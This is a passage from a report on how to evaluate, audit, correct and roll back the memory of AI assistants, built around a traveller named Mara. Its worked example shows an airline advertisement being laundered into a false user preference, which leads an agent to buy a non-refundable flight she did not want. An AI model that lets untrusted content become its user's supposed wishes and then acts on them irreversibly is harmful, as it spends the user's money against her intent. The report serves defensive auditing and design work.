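People checked part of the automatic diagnosis and, in 71 of 86 cases, agreed with it about whether the user had revealed the relevant information. They confirmed that the user had revealed the information in 22 of 30 results that the diagnosis had labelled as memory failures. Replacing the grading model or rewording its instructions changed the ranking only of systems that were nearly tied. The broad comparisons therefore seem sound, but the exact counts of each kind of failure are less certain.

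### OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT

When OpenAI introduced its new background memory process in June 2026, it published scores for three goals: carrying useful facts into later chats, following preferences, and staying current as time passes. It compared the new system with the 2024 system, which used saved memories, and the 2025 system, which combined saved memories with the first background process.

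According to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, factual recall rose from 41.5% to 67.9% and then to 82.8%. The technology site KOCPC read the same first and last figures from OpenAI's chart. Preference-following reportedly rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, apparently between the 2025 and 2026 systems. On questions that depend on the passage of time, AI Tool Briefing gives 9.4% for the original system, and its successors reportedly scored 52.2% and 75.1%. The very low first score is plausible because a saved note about next week's trip kept its wording after the trip was over.

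OpenAI describes the kinds of question it used to test memory. For factual recall, the model has to answer a prompt that depends on something the user said earlier, such as which underwater camera they own. One test of preferences is whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. The announcement's text doesn't include the number of prompts, where they came from, who or what marked the answers, or how much the scores vary.

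The source also doesn't state whether all three memory systems used the same language model. If the 2026 system used a newer model, that could account for part of the improvement. All three scores measure answers, so they don't show how many stored memories were true. Scoring the same model with the relevant old chats in its context would show how much room for improvement remains.

### Scoring changes to the store

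An assistant can answer every question about a person correctly and still be unable to show who changed that person's record. Tests of poisoning, staleness and identity cover particular failures, but Ding and colleagues argue that evaluation should also cover what an agent must do when its stored state changes or needs repair. Their survey of 435 works found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, recovering or giving it up.

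The proposed Always-On Evaluation Protocol (pilot version AOEP-v0) combines an event stream, which lists what happened in order, with snapshots, which are copies of the agent's state at particular moments. In Mara's case, the stream might contain her message about Oslo and the two resulting edits. An evaluator could compare snapshots from before and after the edits to check that the Oslo record was new, the Lyon record was marked as replaced, and her preference about flying hadn't changed.

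AOEP-v0 also includes worked examples, a design for a data validator, and a deterministic scorecard, which always gives the same score for the same input. The scorecard avoids the problem of disagreement between models used as judges.

The pilot illustrates which governance fields are missing from current memory software interfaces. These fields include information such as a record's source, who may use the record, and what it permits the agent to do. If an interface doesn't expose a record's source, an outside evaluator can't check whether an edit preserved it.

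Such a gap doesn't show that the agent behaves badly, and a field that exists may contain false information. The pilot is therefore evidence about what outsiders can inspect, not about how often agents misuse their memories. Ding and colleagues list running the protocol on real systems as an open problem.

### A test for faithful revision

None of these tests follows known facts through scheduled changes and many rounds of rewriting while checking both the memory store and the agent's actions. An evaluator could build such a test from existing parts. *Memora*, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), requires answers that don't rely on invalidated memories, and StateMem tests whether systems track changing facts over about 600 turns.

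The evaluator would start with simulated users whose facts are known in advance, and write a schedule of changes. For Mara, it might look like this:

| Session | What Mara says | What the store should contain | Decision that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She would rather not fly on short trips | The preference, with its condition | Offers a train to Gothenburg, but flights to Japan |
| 5 | She has moved from Lyon to Oslo | Oslo as her current home and Lyon as her former one | Books a taxi to the airport from her Oslo address |
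| 9 | She may go to Bergen in October | A possible trip | In November, doesn't assume that she went |
| 12 | The assistant should forget her complaint about a hotel | No trace of the complaint, including in summaries | Doesn't mention the complaint when suggesting hotels |
| 13 to 30 | Requests about other trips | The same facts as before | Repeats all the decisions above |

The first row needs two decisions because an assistant that had wrongly recorded "Mara never flies" would still pass the Gothenburg test. The earlier facts stay the same throughout the long final stretch, so any change to their records during it is an error.

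One copy of the agent would consolidate its memory after every session. A second copy would receive the same sessions but consolidate only once, at the end, from the original messages. If the first copy did worse, the difference would be an estimate of the damage from repeated rewriting, as in the puzzle experiments that compared streaming with a single pass.

After $n$ rounds, the evaluator would first measure how faithful the store is:

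$$F_n = \frac{\text{facts recorded correctly}}{\text{facts the store should contain}}$$

A fact would count as correct only if the record preserved the person, the value, the time, any condition and the degree of certainty. Software could check addresses and dates, but people should grade at least a sample of the rest, because the models in Liu and Zhao's study accepted most of the unsupported records. Adding deliberately false records would reveal how often a judging model misses an error. The evaluator would score deletions separately, by searching every record and summary for information that should have been deleted.

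The evaluator would then measure conduct in a simulated booking service, looking at the final bookings as well as what the agent said. Two more agents would make the same decisions, one with no memory and one with the raw history in its context. If $C$ is the share of correct decisions, the benefit of the memory is:

$$G_n = \frac{C_n - C_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{raw}} - C_{\text{none}}}$$

$G$ is 0 if the memory was no better than having none and 1 if it was as good as the raw history. Suppose the agent makes 40% of decisions correctly without memory and 90% with the raw history. If it scores 85% with consolidated memory after one round of consolidation and 65% after 20, $G$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. $G$ can exceed 1 if the raw history is so long that the model overlooks things in it.

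The formula also doesn't work for tasks where the raw history makes no difference. In MemAudit, agents with no memory and agents with every message stored both completed 99.935% of tasks, so the denominator would be zero. The evaluator should keep only decisions for which the raw history clearly helps, and choose them before testing any memory system. The evaluator would also have to delete the complaint Mara wanted forgotten from the raw history, or the agent given that history would be using information it shouldn't have.

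Each check should use a temporary copy of the store, since some systems change their records or rankings during retrieval. Runs also need repeating, because a 60% success rate over 200 independent decisions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The margin is wider when several of the decisions concern the same user.

If $F$ fell while $G$ stayed high, the decisions probably didn't depend on the damaged facts, as with "Mara never flies" and the trip to Gothenburg. If $F$ stayed high while $G$ fell, the evaluator could put the correct records directly in the agent's context and repeat the failed decisions. Better decisions would suggest that the problem was retrieval rather than how the model uses the records, and continued failure would suggest the reverse.

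## Auditing, correcting and rolling back a memory

If Mara's assistant buys her a plane ticket she didn't want, a benchmark score won't explain why. Someone has to trace the purchase back through the assistant's memory, correct whatever was wrong there, and deal with the ticket. That person, the auditor, needs to know:

- what the text of a record was when the assistant used it
- where its content came from
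- who has changed it, and when
- which actions relied on it
- which other records came from it

The store as it stands today may answer none of these questions, because someone may have rewritten the record since the purchase.

### What a record has to carry

Ding and colleagues describe a stored item as a record with eight fields:

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

The table fills them in for Mara's preference about flying.

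| Field | Meaning | Mara's record |
|---|---|---|
| $v$, value | The content | "Mara would rather not fly on short trips" |
| $a$, authority | What permits the record to influence an action | Mara's own statement |
| $c$, scope | The users, tools, times and groups it applies to | Mara's own trips |
| $m$, mutability | How it may change | Only a newer statement from Mara may supersede it |
| $p$, provenance | Its sources and the changes made to it | Her message of 12 March, which a model turned into a fact that day |
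| $r$, recoverability handle | Links to the decisions and outside effects it influenced | The proposal for Gothenburg on 8 September |
| $k$, actionability | Its role, such as evidence, preference or policy | Preference |
| $\tau$, timestamp | Its place in the order of events | 12 March |

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the value. If a system discards the other fields, it can't recover them later, no matter how carefully it preserves the text.

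Ding and colleagues also propose five invariants, rules that every change to the store should respect. An agent that keeps nothing between tasks satisfies them automatically.

| Invariant | Rule | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A record may influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and a permission may never silently grow back | Mara withdraws her permission to buy tickets without asking, but the assistant finds the old permission and buys one |
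| Scope non-expansion | A change may narrow a record's scope but not silently widen it | Her father's need for a room near a lift becomes a rule for Mara's own hotels |
| Deletion propagation | A deletion reaches summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and derived records | Mara deletes her Lyon address, but her profile still contains "moved from Lyon" |
| Provenance preservation | Consolidation may shorten a record but must keep enough of its history to check and revise it | An airline's claim that Mara likes flying becomes "Mara likes flying", with no link to the airline |
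| Rollback traceability | Every action keeps a link to the records that justified it | The assistant buys a ticket and saves no list of the records in its context |

Research on agent memory has focused more on retrieval than on auditing or rollback. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieval, 127 with updating, 88 with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback. A work can fall into several categories. None of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires.

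The collection covers only the works they searched for, so these figures don't give shares of all published research. This selection bias probably doesn't explain the low count for rollback, though, since most of the search rounds targeted work on governance and recovery. Newer papers, several from July 2026 or later, have begun to fill the gap.

### Keeping the history of a record

An append-only log preserves old text because each edit adds a new line, with the time, the author and the new content, instead of changing earlier lines. Software works out the current state by reading the lines in order, so an auditor can see what the assistant had on file on 8 September by reading only up to that date.

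*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a log of this kind for coding agents. Each line records an issue, an attempted fix, a confirmed fix, a decision or a note. After every write, fixed rules turn the log into the summary that the agent reads. Because no language model is involved, the same log always produces the same summary, and a developer can discard a damaged summary and rebuild it. A profile written by a model may differ between two runs on the same log.

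To reverse a decision, the agent adds a new one that names the old one in a field called `supersedes`. The old decision stays in the log but disappears from the summary. Without this link, the log is still complete, but a reader may not be able to tell which of two contradictory decisions is in force. During Malo and Qiu's six-month study of their own projects, agents and developers seldom used the field. While only the tool's technical description mentioned it, 9 of 390 decisions had such a link, and 8 of those came from one project within six hours. One outside user reported summaries full of contradictory decisions. Malo and Qiu then explained the field in the agents' instructions, and over the next 17 days 4 of 119 decisions had a link. Nobody counted how many decisions reversed an earlier one, so it isn't clear how many links were missing.

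Their log has two other weaknesses for an auditor. It doesn't record who issued a write, so Malo and Qiu couldn't separate the agents' entries from the developers'. It is also an ordinary text file that anyone with access can alter. A common remedy for the second weakness is to include in each line a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and to keep the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Changing an old line then invalidates every later fingerprint. Ding and colleagues describe MemLineage, which combines a tamper-evident log with a graph of which records came from which.

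Consolidation has to preserve provenance links to show which conversation supports a sentence in a summary, because a log of edits doesn't record this. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the whole conversation history in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens and attaches the identifiers of the source pages to each summary. To answer a question, a small model checks whether the matching summaries are enough. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages first and searches further only if necessary. In the paper's example of lost detail, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences".

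On LoCoMo, the system answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always used the original pages and 75.5% when it used only summaries. Zhu and colleagues report that it needed 54.1% fewer input tokens than the version that always used the pages. That figure excludes the text the small model reads to make its decision, and including it lowers the reduction to about 46%. The small model also failed to identify 28.3% of the questions that needed the original pages.

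In a separate comparison without the links, the system searched all the pages instead. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6% overall, and from 81.7% to 77.5% on questions that went to the original pages. So the links help an agent find evidence, though the gain is small. The study didn't test whether they help a person find the source of an error.

### Replaying a decision

Even a perfect log of the context window shows only which records the model received. It can't show which of them made a difference. An auditor can investigate that by replaying the decision:

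1. Restore a copy of the store as it was just before the call, including importance scores and last-access times.
2. Load the same versions of the scaffold, the ranking rule, the embedding model and the base model.
3. Replace outside services with their recorded responses.
4. Run the call many times, since text generation is partly random.

Without the third step, a replay could buy a second ticket. Ding and colleagues cite work on a related fault, in which an agent restored from a saved state writes its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new ones. The second step may be impossible if the provider has retired the model. Saving the full text of the context at each important action is a simple precaution that lets the auditor at least read what the model received.

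To test one record's influence, the auditor removes it and compares how often the model chooses the action:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{action} \mid \text{all records}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{all records except } i)$$

A value near 0 suggests that the record made little difference, and a value near 1 suggests that the action depended on it. Liu and Zhao used the same logic in their experiments with missing and distorted records.

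The test can mislead when two records have the same content. If a note and a profile line both contain the claim that Mara flies to Bergen, removing either one leaves the other, so each scores about 0 even though together they caused the booking. The auditor should therefore also use the provenance links to find records that share a source and remove them as a group.

Removing a record also frees space in the context window. If the scaffold searches again, the next-ranked record fills that space, and the result shows what would have happened if the removed record had never existed. If the auditor instead fills the space with neutral text of the same length, the result isolates the effect of the record's content. Both tests are reasonable, but they can give different results.

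### Checking a write before it counts

An operator can prevent some of this work by making new records wait for approval. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate writing something down from committing it as a belief. A new record is first tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. Software then makes four checks:

- The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9, as user input does.
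- The record's period of validity includes the present.
- The record doesn't conflict with another value for the same attribute. A write that arrives after a newer one fails. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
- None of the records it derives from is awaiting withdrawal.

While relevant writes are still tentative, the software also blocks actions that nobody can undo, such as refunds.

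Li and colleagues tested the design on 60 scripted traps, and added 30 ordinary tasks so that a system couldn't score well by blocking everything. The design did significantly better than all eight rival systems with four of the five language models, and tied with the best rival with GPT-5.5, the strongest model. It was the only system that caused no downstream harm with any of the models. However, its designers also wrote the test cases, and based them on the failures that the protocol addresses. The main tests with language models didn't include a stricter version of the block on actions, which requires at least one fully approved record.

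They also used software to explore about 5.5 million possible states of the protocol at a reduced scale. The software found no violations in the final version, but it had exposed a bug in an earlier version that left some derived records unrepaired.

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a proposed update is supported by its source. In a test, the system accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 difficult unsupported ones. With no errors in 179 cases, the true error rate on similar cases is probably below about 2%, but updates from attackers and ordinary users may differ from the test cases. The system also keeps a journal of snapshots. After the researchers deliberately corrupted several entries at once, it restored the complete set of active records without information about which entries were corrupted. This is direct evidence of recovery, but only of stored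 state.

Lam and colleagues propose SSGM, an untested framework. Besides checking for contradictions, it filters memory reads, uses access rules to limit retrieval to what a given user may see, and regularly compares the working memory with an unalterable log.

The reading filter admits only records with a trusted cryptographic signature and a high enough freshness score, for example

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

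where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the record's last use, $\eta$ sets how quickly the score falls and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. Suppose $\eta$ is 90 days, $\kappa$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. Mara's preference about flying had gone unused for 180 days by 8 September, so its score would be $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and the filter would drop it although it was still true. Age is a poor guide to whether a preference holds. A signature has limits as well, since a trusted background process would correctly sign a profile line that it had based on an advertisement.

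Lam and colleagues give a mathematical bound on how far a memory can drift when it is checked against the log. If each rewrite adds at most $\epsilon$ of drift, then $T$ rewrites can cause up to $T\epsilon$ of drift. Correcting the memory from the log every $N$ rewrites keeps drift to about $N\epsilon$ at most, however long the agent runs. With a correction every 20 rewrites, for example, the limit is the same after 1,000 rewrites as after 100. The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small, fixed error, which is hard to achieve in practice because models often accept unsupported records. Lam and colleagues also expect the checks to slow the agent down, and suggest running some of them when it is idle.

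Rules that limit a record's use by its source, as in *SAFE-Mem*, need a reliable label of origin. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) cites Louck's TMA-NM, a design that fixes a record's origin when the record is written and has a machine-checked proof. A proof of this kind covers the rules for handling the label, so the label must still be correct when it is first assigned.

The user can approve some writes as well. The assistant could ask Mara before it changes something she said herself, or before it saves anything that lets it spend money. Asking her about every record would soon annoy her.

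### Tracing a wrong booking

Suppose that on 6 October Mara asks her assistant to arrange a weekend in Bergen. The assistant offers a departure on Friday afternoon for 1,400 kroner, and she agrees, thinking it is a train. The assistant buys a non-refundable flight, reserves a taxi to the airport, and sends her arrival time to a friend in Bergen. It is still looking for a hotel when Mara sees the ticket and complains.

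The auditor works backwards from the ticket:

1. The booking log leads to one model call. The saved context of that call contains the profile line "Mara takes trains on short trips but flies to Bergen".
2. According to the version history, a background process wrote this line on 1 October. Before that, the line was "Mara would rather not fly on short trips".
3. The new line has links to two sources, Mara's message of 12 March and a note of 14 September: "Flying is the easiest way for Mara to get to Bergen".
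4. The note links to an advertising email from an airline, which the assistant had opened while looking for a receipt.
5. In a replay, the assistant proposes a flight in 18 of 20 runs with the new profile line and in 3 of 20 with the old one.

The difference in the last step is 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the profile line very probably caused the agent to propose the flight. The flight still appears in 3 runs without that line, perhaps because the train takes almost seven hours.

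The note left out that the claim came from an airline, and the background process then treated it as a fact about Mara, even though nobody had lied to the assistant about what she said. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests for this type of error by having a judging model examine each consolidated memory. The model marks a memory as upgraded if it no longer names the source that limited the claim and now presents a report or suggestion as the user's own preference, decision or standing rule. "An airline's email recommends flying to Bergen" would not be marked.

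### Repairing the record, the summary and the booking

Before changing anything, the auditor follows the links forwards from the note to find everything that depends on it. This includes an episode that is easy to overlook, "Mara agreed to fly to Bergen", which the assistant saved after the purchase. If the auditor leaves it unchanged, the next consolidation could recreate the false preference from it, much as saved memories might prolong the effect of an edited self-description in Tallam's experiment.

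Li and colleagues' protocol has a repair rule for each type of item. It revokes derived beliefs and withdraws summaries until the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It marks actions for reversal if they are reversible, and otherwise logs them as effects that have escaped. For Mara, the repair might look like this:

| Item | Kind of rollback | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Note from the airline's email | Stored state | Revoke it and keep the reason |
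| Profile line | Stored state | Withdraw it and write a new one from Mara's own messages |
| Episode of the purchase | Stored state | Keep it, but add that Mara thought she was agreeing to a train |
| Unfinished hotel search | Workflow | Stop it and release any room on hold |
| Airport taxi | Outside effect | Cancel it |
| Flight | Outside effect | Ask the airline for a refund or credit, and record any loss |
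| Message to her friend | Outside effect | Send a correction |

Ding and colleagues distinguish these three kinds of rollback because they differ greatly in difficulty. An operator can restore stored state from old versions. Undoing a workflow means reversing the completed steps of an unfinished task, usually starting with the latest. An outside effect may be impossible to reverse, since the friend has already read the message and the airline may keep the money. The survey's 27 works are the total for all three kinds, so work on undoing outside effects is rarer still.

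Restoring the whole store to its state on 30 September would be quicker, but it would also erase anything true that Mara had said since then. The assistant should ask Mara before replacing the flight with a train, because she may decide that seven hours is too long for a weekend, and her answer will be a better record than the one it lost.

Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If the background process had saved no link to the note, the repair would never reach the profile. The protocol records that an action must be reversed but doesn't reverse it. It also treats each tool as always reversible or always irreversible, although a taxi booking may be free to cancel on Thursday but not on Friday.

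As described, the rule also revokes every belief derived from a bad record, even if other records support that belief. If Mara had separately told the assistant that she would fly to Bergen, the preference should survive the loss of the email. A careful repair therefore checks a derived record's remaining sources before revoking it.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the request for Bergen and check that the scaffold no longer retrieves the revoked records. Malo and Qiu cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which none of five memory systems enforced a revocation mark by default, and admit that their own software had the same fault until a recent version.

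### When rereading is cheaper than repair

An agent could avoid much of this repair by rereading the original sources whenever it needs them. Chu compared rereading with keeping a memory, using intensive care records. A model had to list a patient's medication after someone withdrew a document as misfiled. In one version, the model reread the current documents each time. In others, it kept extracted facts and summaries, and after the withdrawal it either rebuilt all of them or repaired only those that depended on the withdrawn document.

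The table shows the average number of tokens used per case, including those used to create the memory, for 20 patients whose records Chu had kept out of development.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the documents | 1,827 | 2,018 |
| Rebuild the whole memory | 9,717 | 11,607 |
| Repair only the affected parts | 7,375 | 8,676 |

The repair step alone used one-fifth to one-tenth as many tokens as rebuilding, but most of that advantage disappeared once Chu counted the whole process. No method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. This result mainly confirms that the software worked, since each method removed the document or its derived facts before the model answered.

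The models had more trouble when a document changed and stayed in use. After Chu altered one drug's strength, both models gave the new value for all 13 patients when they reread the documents, but for only 8 or 9 when they used a rebuilt or repaired memory. In every failure, the model had the new value in its context but left it out. With so few patients, the planned statistical tests found no significant difference in overall success.

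When Chu lengthened these short patient records to about 10,000 tokens by adding irrelevant documents, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models stopped extracting early. Rereading only the relevant type of document remained cheapest throughout. Both models are small and old by current standards, but the cost comparison doesn't depend much on their ability. A travel assistant might therefore reread Mara's few messages about flying before an expensive booking and use the profile for everything else.

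### What a user can inspect

Mara has fewer tools than the auditor. For example, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's memory summary page may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI's announcement of the feature describes the page as a summary of memories that the background process has synthesised, so the user is two steps away from the original conversations.

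ChatGPT can also list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email. This comes closer to showing which records an action used, but the list may not include every factor. The "Don't mention this again" control only makes ChatGPT refer to something less often, and it leaves the original source in place.

A provider could let users export every record with its versions and links, and have the scaffold list the records it placed in the context for a given answer. This list would be reliable because the scaffold inserts the records itself, whereas a model asked to explain its answer may produce a plausible guess. A full export would be too long for most people to read, so the short summary is still useful, with each line linked to the records it is based on.

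### Permanent history and the right to erasure

The log that lets an auditor reconstruct Mara's bookings also preserves information she may want deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, for example when it no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions, including for legal obligations and claims. The GDPR applies in Norway as well as France, so Mara has this right in Oslo too.

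Ding and colleagues regard the conflict between keeping a permanent history and deleting records as unresolved. They point out that much of what researchers call forgetting only lowers a record's rank, so the right query can still find it.

One partial answer is to record the deletion in the log, with its date and reason, and keep the deleted text in a separate file that the operator can erase. Anthropic's redaction of old memory versions has a similar aim. Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. Each record needs its own key because Mara may want to erase her Lyon address and keep everything else. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is both a legal and a technical question. Keeping a fingerprint of the deleted text can also be unsafe, since someone could compute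 the fingerprints of likely addresses and look for a match.

None of this removes a summary that repeats the address in new words. The operator needs the provenance links to find one, so deletion depends on the same record-keeping as an audit. The operator deletes every record that came only from the address and rebuilds those that also contain other information, such as Mara's profile, from what remains. If a provider has also used the conversation to train a model, as OpenAI may do with personal accounts that leave the relevant setting on, editing the memory store doesn't change the trained weights.

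Rollback can undo a deletion by accident. If Mara has her Lyon address erased in October and the operator restores a September snapshot in November, the address comes back. The operator therefore needs to keep a list of deleted record numbers, without the records' content, and delete those records from every restored copy before the assistant can read that copy. Once the address is gone, an auditor may no longer be able to explain why the assistant once booked a train from Lyon.
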